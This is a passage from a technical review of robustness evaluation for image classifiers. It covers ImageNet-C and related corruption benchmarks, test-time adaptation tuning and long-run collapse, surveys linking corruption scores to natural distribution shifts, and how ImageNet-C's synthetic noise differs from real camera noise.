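Ten papers dated from January 2025 to September 2026 illustrate current practice. They are not a random sample, so the counts below describe only these ten papers.

Six of them, including *BIRD*, describe corruption tests drawn only from ImageNet-C or its small-image versions:

- *AR2* (2025) repairs trained networks by matching what they attend to in clean and corrupted copies of a picture. The tests are CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. Because the method trains directly on corrupted copies, its scores mean little unless the reader knows which corruptions those were.
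- *MoireDB* (2025) mixes training pictures with computer-generated interference fringes, in the manner of PixMix, and measures robustness on the fifteen CIFAR corruptions.
- *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) gives the mCE on ImageNet-C.
- Mohammad (2026), in *CORE-STACK+*, combines the predictions of up to fourteen existing networks and reports an mCE 4.2 points lower. He counts nineteen corruptions in ImageNet-C, so the four validation corruptions are part of the test.
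- *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* also gives a single average over all nineteen.

The last of these shows how average accuracy can hide overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions. Adding Gaussian noise to TrivialAugment during training raised average accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 86.8% to 91.0%. Gaussian noise is one of the nineteen test corruptions, and three others closely resemble it. A gain of 20 points on those four and none on the other fifteen would produce the same 4.2-point rise. TrivialAugment also includes brightness and contrast changes, which are test corruptions too. The researchers do not mention either overlap.

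The other four papers go further. Muthukumar and colleagues, who study a distance measure rather than a training method, use ImageNet-C-bar and warn that training on particular corruptions can lead to overfitting. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* appears to use the dissimilar corruptions on CIFAR, but on full ImageNet it uses ImageNet-C.

Siedel and colleagues reported separate scores for the old and new corruptions and excluded every noise type in the test sets from their noise augmentation. Georg Siedel was also the lead author of the label-smoothing paper, published five months earlier, so the same researcher followed both practices. The later method still uses TrivialAugment, which includes brightness and contrast operations.

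Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest tests, in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*. They freeze a network's early layers partway through training, or return them to an earlier state, because they found that those layers tolerate corruption best early on. They left AugMix and similar augmentations out of their basic training recipe, which removes the most obvious source of overlap with the test corruptions.

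They tested on four corruption sets, and the results varied widely. For MobileNetV2, a small network, on 100 ImageNet categories, freezing the early layers lowered the mCE by 3.0 points on ImageNet-C, 0.5 on ImageNet-C-bar, 1.0 on ImageNet-3DCC and 1.6 on corrupted versions of newly collected photographs. They report an average improvement of 1.6 points. A reader who saw only that average, or only the ImageNet-C figure, would not know that the gain was much smaller on ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions are dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C. Their comparison with rival methods uses only ImageNet-C.

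Clear labelling also matters. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* lists a "test accuracy" of 60.8% for a plain ResNet-50, next to 77.9% for a network trained with Mixup augmentation. The same row lists the plain network's errors on fifteen corruptions, which also average 60.8%. So the 60.8% is almost certainly an error rate on corrupted images, placed in a column meant for accuracy on clean ones. Readers can spot this only because the row includes the result for each corruption.

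### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. Siedel and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, NoisyMix was the best method in RobustBench's corruption rankings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. NoisyMix combines AugMix with blending pairs of pictures and injecting noise, both in the pictures and inside the network. Siedel and colleagues averaged their results over the fifteen original corruptions to compare them with the leaderboard.

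Three of the fifteen test corruptions are noise, so a method that injects noise has an advantage on a fifth of the score. NoisyMix may still be a good method, since AugMix keeps much of its gain on dissimilar corruptions. But a high rank doesn't show how much of a method's score comes from resemblance to the test noise and how much from robustness to dissimilar corruptions. All the top corruption entries used rule-based augmentations, so their developers could list every operation and mark the ones that resemble a test corruption.

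### Tuning methods that adapt during testing

Test-time adaptation has a more serious version of the same problem. These methods update the network on unlabelled test images, so settings such as the size of each update take effect during the test. In real use, nobody has the labels needed to find the best values.

In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) note that most papers in this area list their final settings without explaining the choice. They ran seven methods, mostly with eight to sixteen combinations of settings each, and compared several ways of picking one. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, where a ResNet-50 without adaptation scores 18.0.

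| Method | Chosen with all test labels | Chosen on CIFAR-100-C | Chosen by accuracy on clean images | Chosen with 100 test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 36.0 | 14.6 | 28.9 | 32.3 |
| AdaContrast | 33.3 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 31.8 |
| Tent | 31.4 | 31.1 | 28.0 | 30.3 |
| MEMO | 25.0 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 23.6 |

EATA is the best of the four methods when its settings are chosen using the test labels, but it is the worst, and worse than no adaptation, when they are chosen on CIFAR-100-C. The usual way of reporting results therefore favours methods with more settings to tune, because they have more chances to fit the test. MEMO's results barely depend on how its settings are chosen, probably because it resets to the original network after every image and so cannot accumulate mistakes.

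Settings that work on a short test can also fail on a longer one. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C images ten times, Tent scored 28.7% with settings chosen on another dataset and 60.4% with settings chosen using the test labels.

They also disclose that AdaContrast, MEMO and a third method alter the test images while adapting, and that some of these alterations appear in the benchmarks. AdaContrast, for example, uses Gaussian blur and colour changes, and this overlap may partly explain its strong results on ImageNet-C.

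### The continually changing corruptions test

Short tests miss another failure. Researchers had usually tested long-term adaptation on the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, run one after another at the highest severity, for a total of 750,000 images. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a test ten times as long, called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC).

Every CCC image has two ImageNet-C corruptions. One weakens while the other strengthens, in steps of a quarter of a severity level, and then a new corruption replaces the one that weakened. To keep the difficulty steady, Press and colleagues first measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on every combination, which took more than 463 million corrupted images. They then chose paths along which that accuracy stayed near 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard). Each difficulty level has nine runs, one for each combination of three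 speeds of change and three orders of corruptions.

They say a method has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same network without adaptation. The table gives average ResNet-50 accuracy in percent.

| Method | Fifteen corruptions in a row | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
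| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA was the best published method on the shorter test but classified only about 1% of images correctly on the medium level of the longer one. Six of the seven earlier methods that train on the test images collapsed on that level. The exception, EATA, has a penalty that keeps the network close to its starting weights. It also collapsed when Press and colleagues used a vision transformer, with 38.5% accuracy against 42.0% without adaptation.

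RDumb is a deliberately simple baseline that runs ETA and restores the original network every 1,000 updates. It beat every earlier method in the table, but it can still collapse. On the hard level, with one of nine network designs, it scored 8.0%, compared with 9.3% for no adaptation.

Press and colleagues chose the reset interval on the four extra corruptions and then tested on the fifteen. The four are suited to this use, and it avoids tuning on the test set. Accuracy on the four was 46.0% with a reset every 500 updates, 46.7% at 1,000 and 46.4% at 2,000, so the exact choice hardly mattered. They also kept an inherited setting at its published value, even though they had found that other values did better on CCC.

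CCC mixes the same fifteen corruptions, so it tests whether a method keeps working over a long run but not whether it can handle unfamiliar corruptions. Press and colleagues partly filled this gap by running the twelve corruptions of ImageNet-3DCC in sequence. RDumb reached 45.2% accuracy and EATA 43.6%, compared with 31.5% without adaptation.

### Replies to RDumb

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, agree that resets help but object to a fixed schedule, because each full reset erases useful learning and lowers accuracy until the network adapts again. Their method measures how concentrated the network's predictions are on a few categories, since rising concentration is an early sign of collapse. When the concentration exceeds its running average, the method resets only the layers nearest the output, and it resets more of them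 if the rise is large.

Lim and colleagues report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on the hard level of CCC. This is almost certainly a relative figure, since RDumb's accuracy there was under 10%, so the gain is probably a few percentage points. The method also replaces one setting, the reset interval, with at least five. They checked their warning signal against accuracy on the same level of CCC, so their main result comes from a benchmark they also used to help justify the design.

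*RDumb++* (2026) is another variant that responds to changes in the incoming images. Its test uses nine streams from the medium level of CCC, each with one million images instead of the original 7.5 million. These streams are only a third longer than the older sequence on which ETA had looked stable, so the test could miss a slow collapse.

### What to report

The evidence favours five habits.

1. **Fix the settings first.** Choose them on corruptions that are not in the final test, and state how many combinations you tried. The four extra corruptions are adequate for this and should stay out of the test average.
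2. **List the training operations.** Mark each one that matches or resembles a test corruption, and give the score again without the affected corruptions, as Rusak and colleagues did for noise.
3. **Add a second set, and check it against the method.** ImageNet-C-bar suits most augmentations but not those that overlay waves or fringes, because it contains wave patterns itself. A method like *MoireDB* needs a different second set.
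4. **Keep the results apart.** Give clean accuracy, a score for each test set and the error on each corruption, next to the same network with standard training.
5. **Run adaptation methods for a long time.** Choose their settings without test labels, and include both a network that does not adapt and one that resets at regular intervals.

Most of this takes little compute. ImageNet-C-bar has 2.5 million images, so adding it to an ImageNet-C evaluation requires about two-thirds more testing and no extra training.

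## Corruption scores and accuracy on new photographs across many models

Tests on held-out corruptions don't show whether a gain on ImageNet-C extends to unaltered photographs. Researchers have mostly studied this with surveys, in which they score many trained networks on synthetic corruptions and on a set of new images, then calculate the correlation between the two scores. A correlation of 1 means that the networks lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that the scores have no linear relation. Surveys need little computation because other people have already trained the networks. Their weakness, as with leaderboards, is that the networks differ in many ways at once.

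Five test sets appear in most of these surveys:

- **ImageNetV2** is a new ImageNet test set that researchers collected by repeating the original procedure.
- **ObjectNet** has photographs of objects at unusual angles and against varied backgrounds, with 113 categories that match ImageNet's.
- **ImageNet-A** has photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist that a ResNet-50 misclassified.
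- **ImageNet-R** has paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories.
- **ImageNet-Sketch** has drawings of objects from all 1,000 categories.

All five are natural distribution shifts, since nobody edited the images to make them harder. But nobody chose the images for noise, blur or bad weather, and ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch consist of artistic depictions instead of ordinary photographs.

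### Effective and relative robustness

Raw scores on these sets are hard to interpret because, like the mCE, they partly reflect clean accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two hypothetical networks. The first falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test set to 75% on a shifted one, and the second falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images but loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

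Their remedy is to ask how accurate a network should be under the shift, given its clean accuracy. They take networks with ordinary training, plot accuracy on the shifted set against accuracy on the standard set, and fit a line. The line gives an expected accuracy $\beta(x)$ for any clean accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is the amount by which a network $f$ exceeds it:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f))$$

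They fit the line after converting each accuracy $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and makes the points lie closer to a straight line. If the line predicted 68% for the first imaginary network and 80% for the second, their effective robustness would be +7 and −4 points. The largest Noisy Student network, a real example, has 88.3% clean accuracy. The line predicts that its accuracy will drop 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, but its accuracy drops only 7.5, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points.

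A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless, if it lowers clean accuracy so much that accuracy on the shifted images falls too. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness. It is the accuracy of the treated network $f'$ under the shift minus that of the same network without the treatment, $f$:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)$$

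A useful method needs both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness. On a test of whether a network stays correct across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained ResNet-50s averaged +4.3 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness. They were steadier than other networks with similarly low clean accuracy, but an ordinary ResNet-50 would have classified more of the images correctly.

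### The survey of 204 networks

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, for a total of about a billion predictions. The networks included 78 with standard training, 86 with some robustness method, and 30 trained on much more data than the usual ImageNet training set. The conditions included 38 versions of the common corruptions, most of the sets listed above, and individual frames from two video collections.

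Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on new photographs very well. The line through the standard networks explained nearly all the variation on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was rarely more than 1.5 points from zero.

They then also calculated effective robustness on the corruptions and correlated it with effective robustness on each natural set. They left out the standard networks, whose effective robustness is close to zero by construction.

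| Natural test set | Correlation with effective robustness on corruptions |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 |
| Frames from ImageNet videos | 0.61 |
| Frames from YouTube videos | 0.52 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues conclude that the synthetic measures are at most weakly predictive of natural robustness. The first three rows fit that conclusion well, but the correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 on the video frames are moderate. They may be higher because video frames are more often compressed or slightly blurred than photographs people choose to post. However, the people who assembled these two video sets checked that the subjects were not very blurry, which removed some of the images on which tolerance of blur would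 help most.

The survey includes several methods whose ImageNet-C scores appear throughout this literature. The networks below are all ResNet-50s. Figures are in percent, except effective robustness, which is in points.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.8 |
| Stylized-ImageNet and ordinary images | 74.6 | 47.9 | +0.6 |
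| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.5 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | +0.7 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.1 |

DeepAugment with AugMix raised accuracy on corruptions by almost 17 points, yet its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is within a point of the plain network's. The gain may still be real, because ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs, where tolerating heavy noise helps little. But a large gain on corruptions is not evidence of a general ability to cope with new data.

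### Corruptions that predict well but do not help

Averaging over all the corruptions could hide a few that predict natural robustness well, so Taori and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each corruption and natural robustness. On ImageNetV2, brightness (0.56) and colour saturation (0.55) had the highest correlations, while Gaussian noise was close to zero (0.08). On the frames from ImageNet videos, defocus blur and Gaussian blur reached 0.65. No corruption predicted robustness well on every natural test set.

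These correlations are a poor basis for choosing a benchmark because they depend so much on how someone implements and saves a corruption. The 0.56 correlation for brightness comes from the published ImageNet-C files, which are lightly compressed. When Taori and colleagues computed the brightness change in memory with their own program, the correlation fell to 0.34, and on ObjectNet it fell from 0.48 to 0.11.

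Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on individual corruptions to test whether robustness to corruptions such as brightness changes causes robustness on new photographs. On ImageNetV2, the brightness-trained network had an effective robustness of −0.28 points and the saturation-trained network −0.27, negligibly different from the plain network's −0.36. Saturation training did make the network robust to saturation changes, under which it lost only 1 point of accuracy, compared with 12 for a plain network. But it still lost 18 points across neighbouring video frames, compared with 19 for the plain network.

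The experiment applied a random corruption to each training image, so the networks may have seen few clean ones. The network trained on defocus blur classified only 31.9% of clean images correctly. The early blur experiments failed in the same way. This weakness could hide some benefit, but it matters less for brightness and saturation, where clean accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

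Training on corruptions did help on one natural test set, the YouTube frames. Training on JPEG compression gave an effective robustness of 5.4 points and a relative robustness of 6.3 points there, and training on Gaussian noise gave 3.6 and 4.0. This set has only 2,530 images in 24 broad categories, and the line fits it less well than the other sets. Still, online video does have compression artifacts, so this result is what we would expect if training on a corruption helps mainly on images that have that corruption.

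### More data, and an exception for renditions

Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that improved effective robustness on several natural test sets. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories gained 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and ResNeXt networks pretrained on a billion Instagram images gained about 1.5. The effect was inconsistent, as a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.2.

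The amount of training data alone does not seem to be the cause. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet, or on fewer of its categories, accuracy changed but effective robustness did not. They suspect that the variety of the data or the quality of its labels matters more, though they could not rule out that quantity has an effect only in datasets larger than ImageNet.

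ImageNet-R is the main case in which a method with a good corruption score also did well on natural images. The DeepAugment study reported better accuracy on renditions, and Taori and colleagues confirmed it after correcting for clean accuracy. DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on a ResNeXt-101 and 10.2 on a ResNet-50. Neither network had any effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. A plausible explanation is that these augmentations scramble texture and colour, the main ways paintings and toys differ from photographs, but leave alone the viewpoint and background, which ObjectNet changes.

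Some networks trained on web images did better still on ImageNet-R, with up to 29.1 points, but the earlier caution about renditions in web images applies to them and not to DeepAugment's networks, which trained only on ImageNet.

### The survey with balanced corruptions

Perhaps ImageNet-C predicts badly because its corruptions are badly chosen. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested this idea in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, using the overlapping score they had devised, which measures how far training on one corruption protects against another. They calculated the score for every pair of 40 corruptions, then sorted the corruptions into six groups by their patterns of overlap. Five groups have a recognisable theme: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture.

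The groups remained valid on separate networks. Across 21 models, accuracy losses had an average correlation of 0.67 for two corruptions in the same group and 0.10 for two in different groups.

Next they generated thousands of random benchmarks from the 40 corruptions and measured how well each one predicted accuracy losses on the five natural sets. Three properties improved the average correlation:

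- **More groups.** Six corruptions from two groups gave 0.67, and six corruptions from six groups gave 0.72.
- **Balance.** With twelve corruptions from all six groups, two from each gave 0.74, while the most lopsided selections gave 0.68.
- **Size.** Taking three corruptions from each group instead of one raised the correlation from 0.72 to 0.75.

The table compares ImageNet-C with the largest balanced selections, which have eighteen corruptions each.

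| Natural test set | ImageNet-C | Balanced selections |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| ObjectNet | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The improvement averages 0.05 and appears in only three of the five sets. On ImageNetV2, the set closest to the original ImageNet, the balanced selections predict worse, and Laugros and colleagues do not explain why. With only 21 networks, a single correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89. The comparison between benchmarks is more precise than this interval suggests because both use the same networks, but the paper tests only whether each correlation differs from zero, not whether one exceeds the other.

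### Why the two surveys disagree

The surveys differ most strikingly on ImageNet-C itself. Laugros and colleagues found that it predicts losses on ImageNetV2 with a correlation of 0.86, whereas Taori and colleagues found 0.24 for a similar set of corruptions. Three differences in method probably explain most of the gap.

The first is the measure of robustness. Laugros and colleagues used the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under the shift. This drop depends on clean accuracy. In Taori and colleagues' results, a plain ResNet-50 loses 34.5 points on corruptions and the more accurate EfficientNet-B4 loses 25.0, although both had standard training. The drop on ImageNet-A shrinks too, because among networks more accurate than a ResNet-50, each extra point of clean accuracy comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Two drops that shrink as networks get better will correlate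 even if tolerance of noise does not improve accuracy on new photographs.

Laugros and colleagues note that accuracy drops should be compared only between networks with similar clean accuracy, and report that their 21 networks meet this condition. But the 21 include a plain ResNet-18 and a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram pictures, and in the larger survey these two kinds of network score 69.8% and 84.2% on clean images.

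In an earlier study of video, Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour corruptions and steadiness across frames. But when Taori and colleagues took clean accuracy into account and used more carefully checked frames, they found correlations of 0.1 to 0.5.

The correlation also depends on which networks are surveyed. Laugros and colleagues used six plain networks and others built from them with fifteen robustness methods, mostly one network per method. The larger survey has many adversarially trained networks, which behave differently from the rest. On ImageNet-R, its correlation between the two kinds of robustness is 0.35 over all the non-standard networks but 0.76 among those with robustness methods other than adversarial training. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s and also often found that trends among adversarially trained networks were unrelated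 to those among the others. Adding a dozen networks from one family can therefore change a survey's correlation considerably.

The claim that balanced selections beat ImageNet-C is in some doubt because Laugros and colleagues used the same five natural sets twice. They derived their three rules by checking which benchmarks best predicted those sets, then used the sets again to compare the resulting benchmarks with ImageNet-C. This is the kind of overfitting that held-out corruptions are meant to prevent, though it is mild because the rules are simple, few in number and helpful on nearly every set. Deriving the rules from three of the natural sets and testing them on the other two would remove the doubt. Measuring effective robustness instead of the drop would show how much of the 0.75 depends on clean accuracy.

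### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In the largest recent survey, *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 networks on ImageNet-C and on five sets of unusual images: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, and stylised, edge-only and silhouette versions of objects. They divided each score by the network's clean accuracy. They also compared matched groups, such as networks with the same design but different training, which is more informative than one correlation over all 326.

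| Change in training | Networks per group | ImageNet-C | Unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised → adversarial training | 11 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Supervised → pretrained without labels, then fine-tuned | 25 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
| Supervised → semi-supervised | 13 | 0.58 → 0.45 | 0.59 → 0.59 |
| Supervised → trained to match images and text | 24 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |

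The two scores rise together only in the second row. Networks trained to match images and text, such as CLIP, are as accurate on drawings and silhouettes as on photographs, but they keep no more of their accuracy under corruption than ordinary networks do. ImageNet-C alone therefore doesn't show their main strength. That strength comes partly from the many artistic images in web collections, though Hesse and colleagues found that these networks also beat others trained on similarly large collections.

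Most of the changes on ImageNet-C in this table are small enough to be due to chance. The drop for semi-supervised networks, which learn from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled images, is larger, but even that passes only a lenient test ($p < 0.2$). It also conflicts with the older survey by Taori and colleagues, in which the two semi-supervised ResNet-50s keep 63% and 66% of their clean accuracy under corruption and the plain one keeps 55%. Hesse and colleagues' statement that semi-supervised training clearly harms robustness to corruption is therefore doubtful.

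Dividing accuracy under corruption by clean accuracy also corrects for clean accuracy less fully than effective robustness does. For example, among the standard networks in the older survey, ResNet-50 keeps 55% of its clean accuracy under corruption and EfficientNet-B4 keeps 70%.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (August 2026) found a similar mismatch on a small scale. In its controlled comparison of vision transformers trained in different ways, including fine-tuning and training from scratch, the networks ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts. The paper leaves the difference unresolved because it rests on one fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch, and it notes that the training augmentations may interact differently with the corruptions in each case. One network's accuracy on ImageNet-C also rose from 64.5% at epoch 145 to 70.7% at the end of training,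 with no change to its design. In surveys that mix fully and partly trained networks, differences that seem to come from method may therefore come from training time.

Averaging over severities can also hide differences between networks, such as when one is best under mild damage but poor under severe damage. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested classifiers on changes that increase gradually and found that their ranking depends on the strength of the change. The ranking also varied across seven strengths of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption.

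Agreement is sometimes stronger in surveys of tasks other than classification. For networks that label every pixel of a street scene, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, found a correlation of 0.76 between average scores on synthetic corruptions and average scores in real bad weather and darkness. They used raw scores, so some of the correlation may arise because networks that are better overall score higher on both.

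### Fine-tuned networks on 172 pairs of datasets

The ImageNet surveys all rely on the same few natural test sets. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) used a much wider range in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuning more than 31,000 networks of nine designs on datasets that included wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides. They tested each network on images from its own dataset, on copies of those images with 17 types of corruption, and on a related dataset with the same categories, such as the same objects photographed elsewhere. This gave 172 pairs of training and new datasets.

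Error on the corrupted copies correlated strongly with error on the new dataset. To test whether corruption scores added information beyond clean accuracy, Wenzel and colleagues predicted accuracy on the new dataset from accuracy on the original one and correlated the residuals with the corruption scores. The correlation was weak, so most of the information was already in clean accuracy, as in the ImageNet surveys. The best predictor was accuracy on other real datasets that differed from the training data, which did add information beyond clean accuracy.

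As a partial exception, corruption scores were more informative for networks trained on artificial images, such as sketches or simulated scenes, and tested on real ones than for networks trained on real images and tested on artificial ones.

The survey also shows that effective robustness can't always be measured soundly, because its baseline is a line relating accuracy on the new dataset to clean accuracy. Only some of the 172 pairs followed a clear line. In others, networks with nearly the same clean accuracy differed widely on the new data, all the networks failed on it, or the two accuracies showed no relation. ImageNetV2 fits its line so well because it is almost a copy of the original test.

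Although corruption scores predicted little, fine-tuning with AugMix or RandAugment raised accuracy on the new datasets overall, with the largest gains mostly where training images were scarce. This comparison is closer to an experiment because Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned the same designs with and without augmentation. A method can therefore improve accuracy on new data even though its corruption score is a poor guide to the size of the improvement.

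### What a correlation cannot show about one method

Even a very high correlation between accuracy on ImageNet-C and on new photographs across existing networks does not show that a new augmentation method's gain on ImageNet-C will carry over to new photographs. Suppose twenty networks have accuracies of 40%, 41% and so on up to 59% on corruptions, and each is exactly five points less accurate on new photographs, so the correlation is 1. Someone then retrains the network that scored 50% and 45%, using the test corruptions themselves. Its accuracy rises to 60% on corruptions and stays at 45% on new photographs. The correlation across all 21 networks, including both the original and retrained versions, is still 0.94, although the method's ten-point gain on corruptions came with no gain on new photographs.

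The correlation stays high because it mostly reflects differences among the other twenty networks, such as their size and training data. When a method overfits to the benchmark, only that method's corruption score becomes a poor guide to its accuracy on new photographs, so a survey of many models can easily miss it. In the brightness experiment, for example, robustness to brightness predicted robustness on ImageNetV2 better than robustness to any other corruption did, but training on brightness gave almost no improvement.

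A low correlation across models is weak evidence against a particular method. DeepAugment with AugMix did well on ImageNet-R even though the correlation across all non-standard networks was only 0.35. A method that helps with blur might also not improve accuracy on ImageNetV2, which has few blurry pictures, but could still help a camera on a moving vehicle.

For a single method, the better test is a controlled comparison with and without it, repeated several times. Relative robustness directly measures the gain on a natural set, and effective robustness shows whether that gain exceeds what higher clean accuracy would bring. Differences on ImageNetV2 are often under a point, which training randomness alone can produce, so repeated runs matter more there than on ImageNet-C.

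## Synthetic corruption formulas compared with real cameras, weather and compression

Surveys of many models can show that corruption scores are only weakly related to accuracy on new photographs, but not why. One possible reason is that the fifteen synthetic corruptions differ from the faults they imitate. Comparing each formula with the physics of the real fault shows where the two differ.

When a camera takes a photograph, light passes through air that may hold fog or snow, a lens focuses it, a sensor measures it, and the camera's software turns the measurements into a picture and compresses the file. Someone may later shrink the picture and compress it again. The ImageNet-C programs act after all of these steps. *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a PyPI package of these programs, takes a finished colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as input, so it adds fog, lens blur and sensor noise to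 a picture that the camera has already processed and a researcher has already shrunk. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes such benchmarks as effective stress tests but criticises them for grouping corruptions by benchmark design rather than by how images form.

The parameters below are from yamle, a software library that adapts the original ImageNet-C code. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and lists of five numbers go from mildest to most severe.

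### Sensor noise

For Gaussian noise, the program adds an independent random number to each colour value of each pixel. The standard deviation is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 or 0.38, and it is the same in dark and bright areas. For shot noise, the program replaces each value $x$ with

$$y = \frac{\mathrm{Poisson}(cx)}{c}, \qquad c = 60,\ 25,\ 12,\ 5,\ 3$$

where $\mathrm{Poisson}(cx)$ is a random count with average $cx$. This imitates a sensor that collects only $c$ particles of light, on average, at a white pixel. The variance of the result is $x/c$, so brighter pixels get more noise.

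In a real sensor, both kinds of noise occur together. If $s$ is the amount of light that reaches a pixel, the variance of the measurement is approximately

$$\mathrm{variance} = a s + b$$

The term $as$ comes from the random arrival of light, and $b$ from the electronics. *Rawgment* (2022) uses this model because it fits real sensor noise well, although more detailed models exist. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise resembles the $b$ term alone, and its shot noise the $as$ term alone.

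The larger difference is that the formula for real sensors applies to raw measurements, before the camera's software adjusts them with a tone curve. This curve brightens dark tones much more than bright ones, which also magnifies the noise in dark areas. A common approximation of the curve raises each raw value to the power $1/2.2$.

Suppose an imaginary sensor with $a = 0.001$ and $b = 0.00001$ records two grey pixels. The dark one has a raw value of 0.02, so its noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.001 \times 0.02 + 0.00001} \approx 0.0055$. The tone curve has a slope of about 3.8 at that value, which raises the noise to 0.021. The bright pixel has more noise at first, but the slope there is only about 0.66, which reduces the noise.

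| | Dark pixel | Bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Raw value | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Noise in the raw value | 0.0055 | 0.0226 |
| Value in the finished picture | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Noise in the finished picture | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| ImageNet-C shot noise, mildest | 0.053 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet-C Gaussian noise, mildest | 0.080 | 0.080 |

In the finished picture, the dark pixel is noisier than the bright one. ImageNet-C's shot noise instead makes the bright pixel twice as noisy as the dark one, because it applies a formula for raw light to values that have already been through a tone curve.

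ImageNet-C's noise is also strong. The imaginary sensor collects only about 1,000 photons at a white pixel, but even the mildest shot noise corresponds to 60. Shrinking a photograph to half its width and height averages every four pixels into one, which halves independent noise, so noise of 0.08 in the shrunken picture corresponds to about 0.16 in the original.

The camera's software also correlates the noise in neighbouring pixels. Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and the software estimates the other two from the pixels around it, a step called demosaicing. An error in one pixel therefore spreads to its neighbours and into the other colours. Denoising then removes fine grain but can leave blotches, and sharpening strengthens any noise that remains. *Pseudo-ISP* (2021) attributes the noise in real photographs to both the sensor and the software.

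*Generating Training Data for Denoising Real RGB Images via Camera Pipeline Simulation* (2019) found that a network trained on noise from a simulated camera cleaned real phone pictures with about half the squared error (a 3-decibel gain) of one trained on independent Gaussian noise. Simulating the camera's demosaicing and denoising steps was important for the gain. Classifiers may be less sensitive to the exact form of the noise, because they only have to recognise the subject and don't need to separate noise from the picture as precisely as a denoising network does.

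### Tests with more realistic noise

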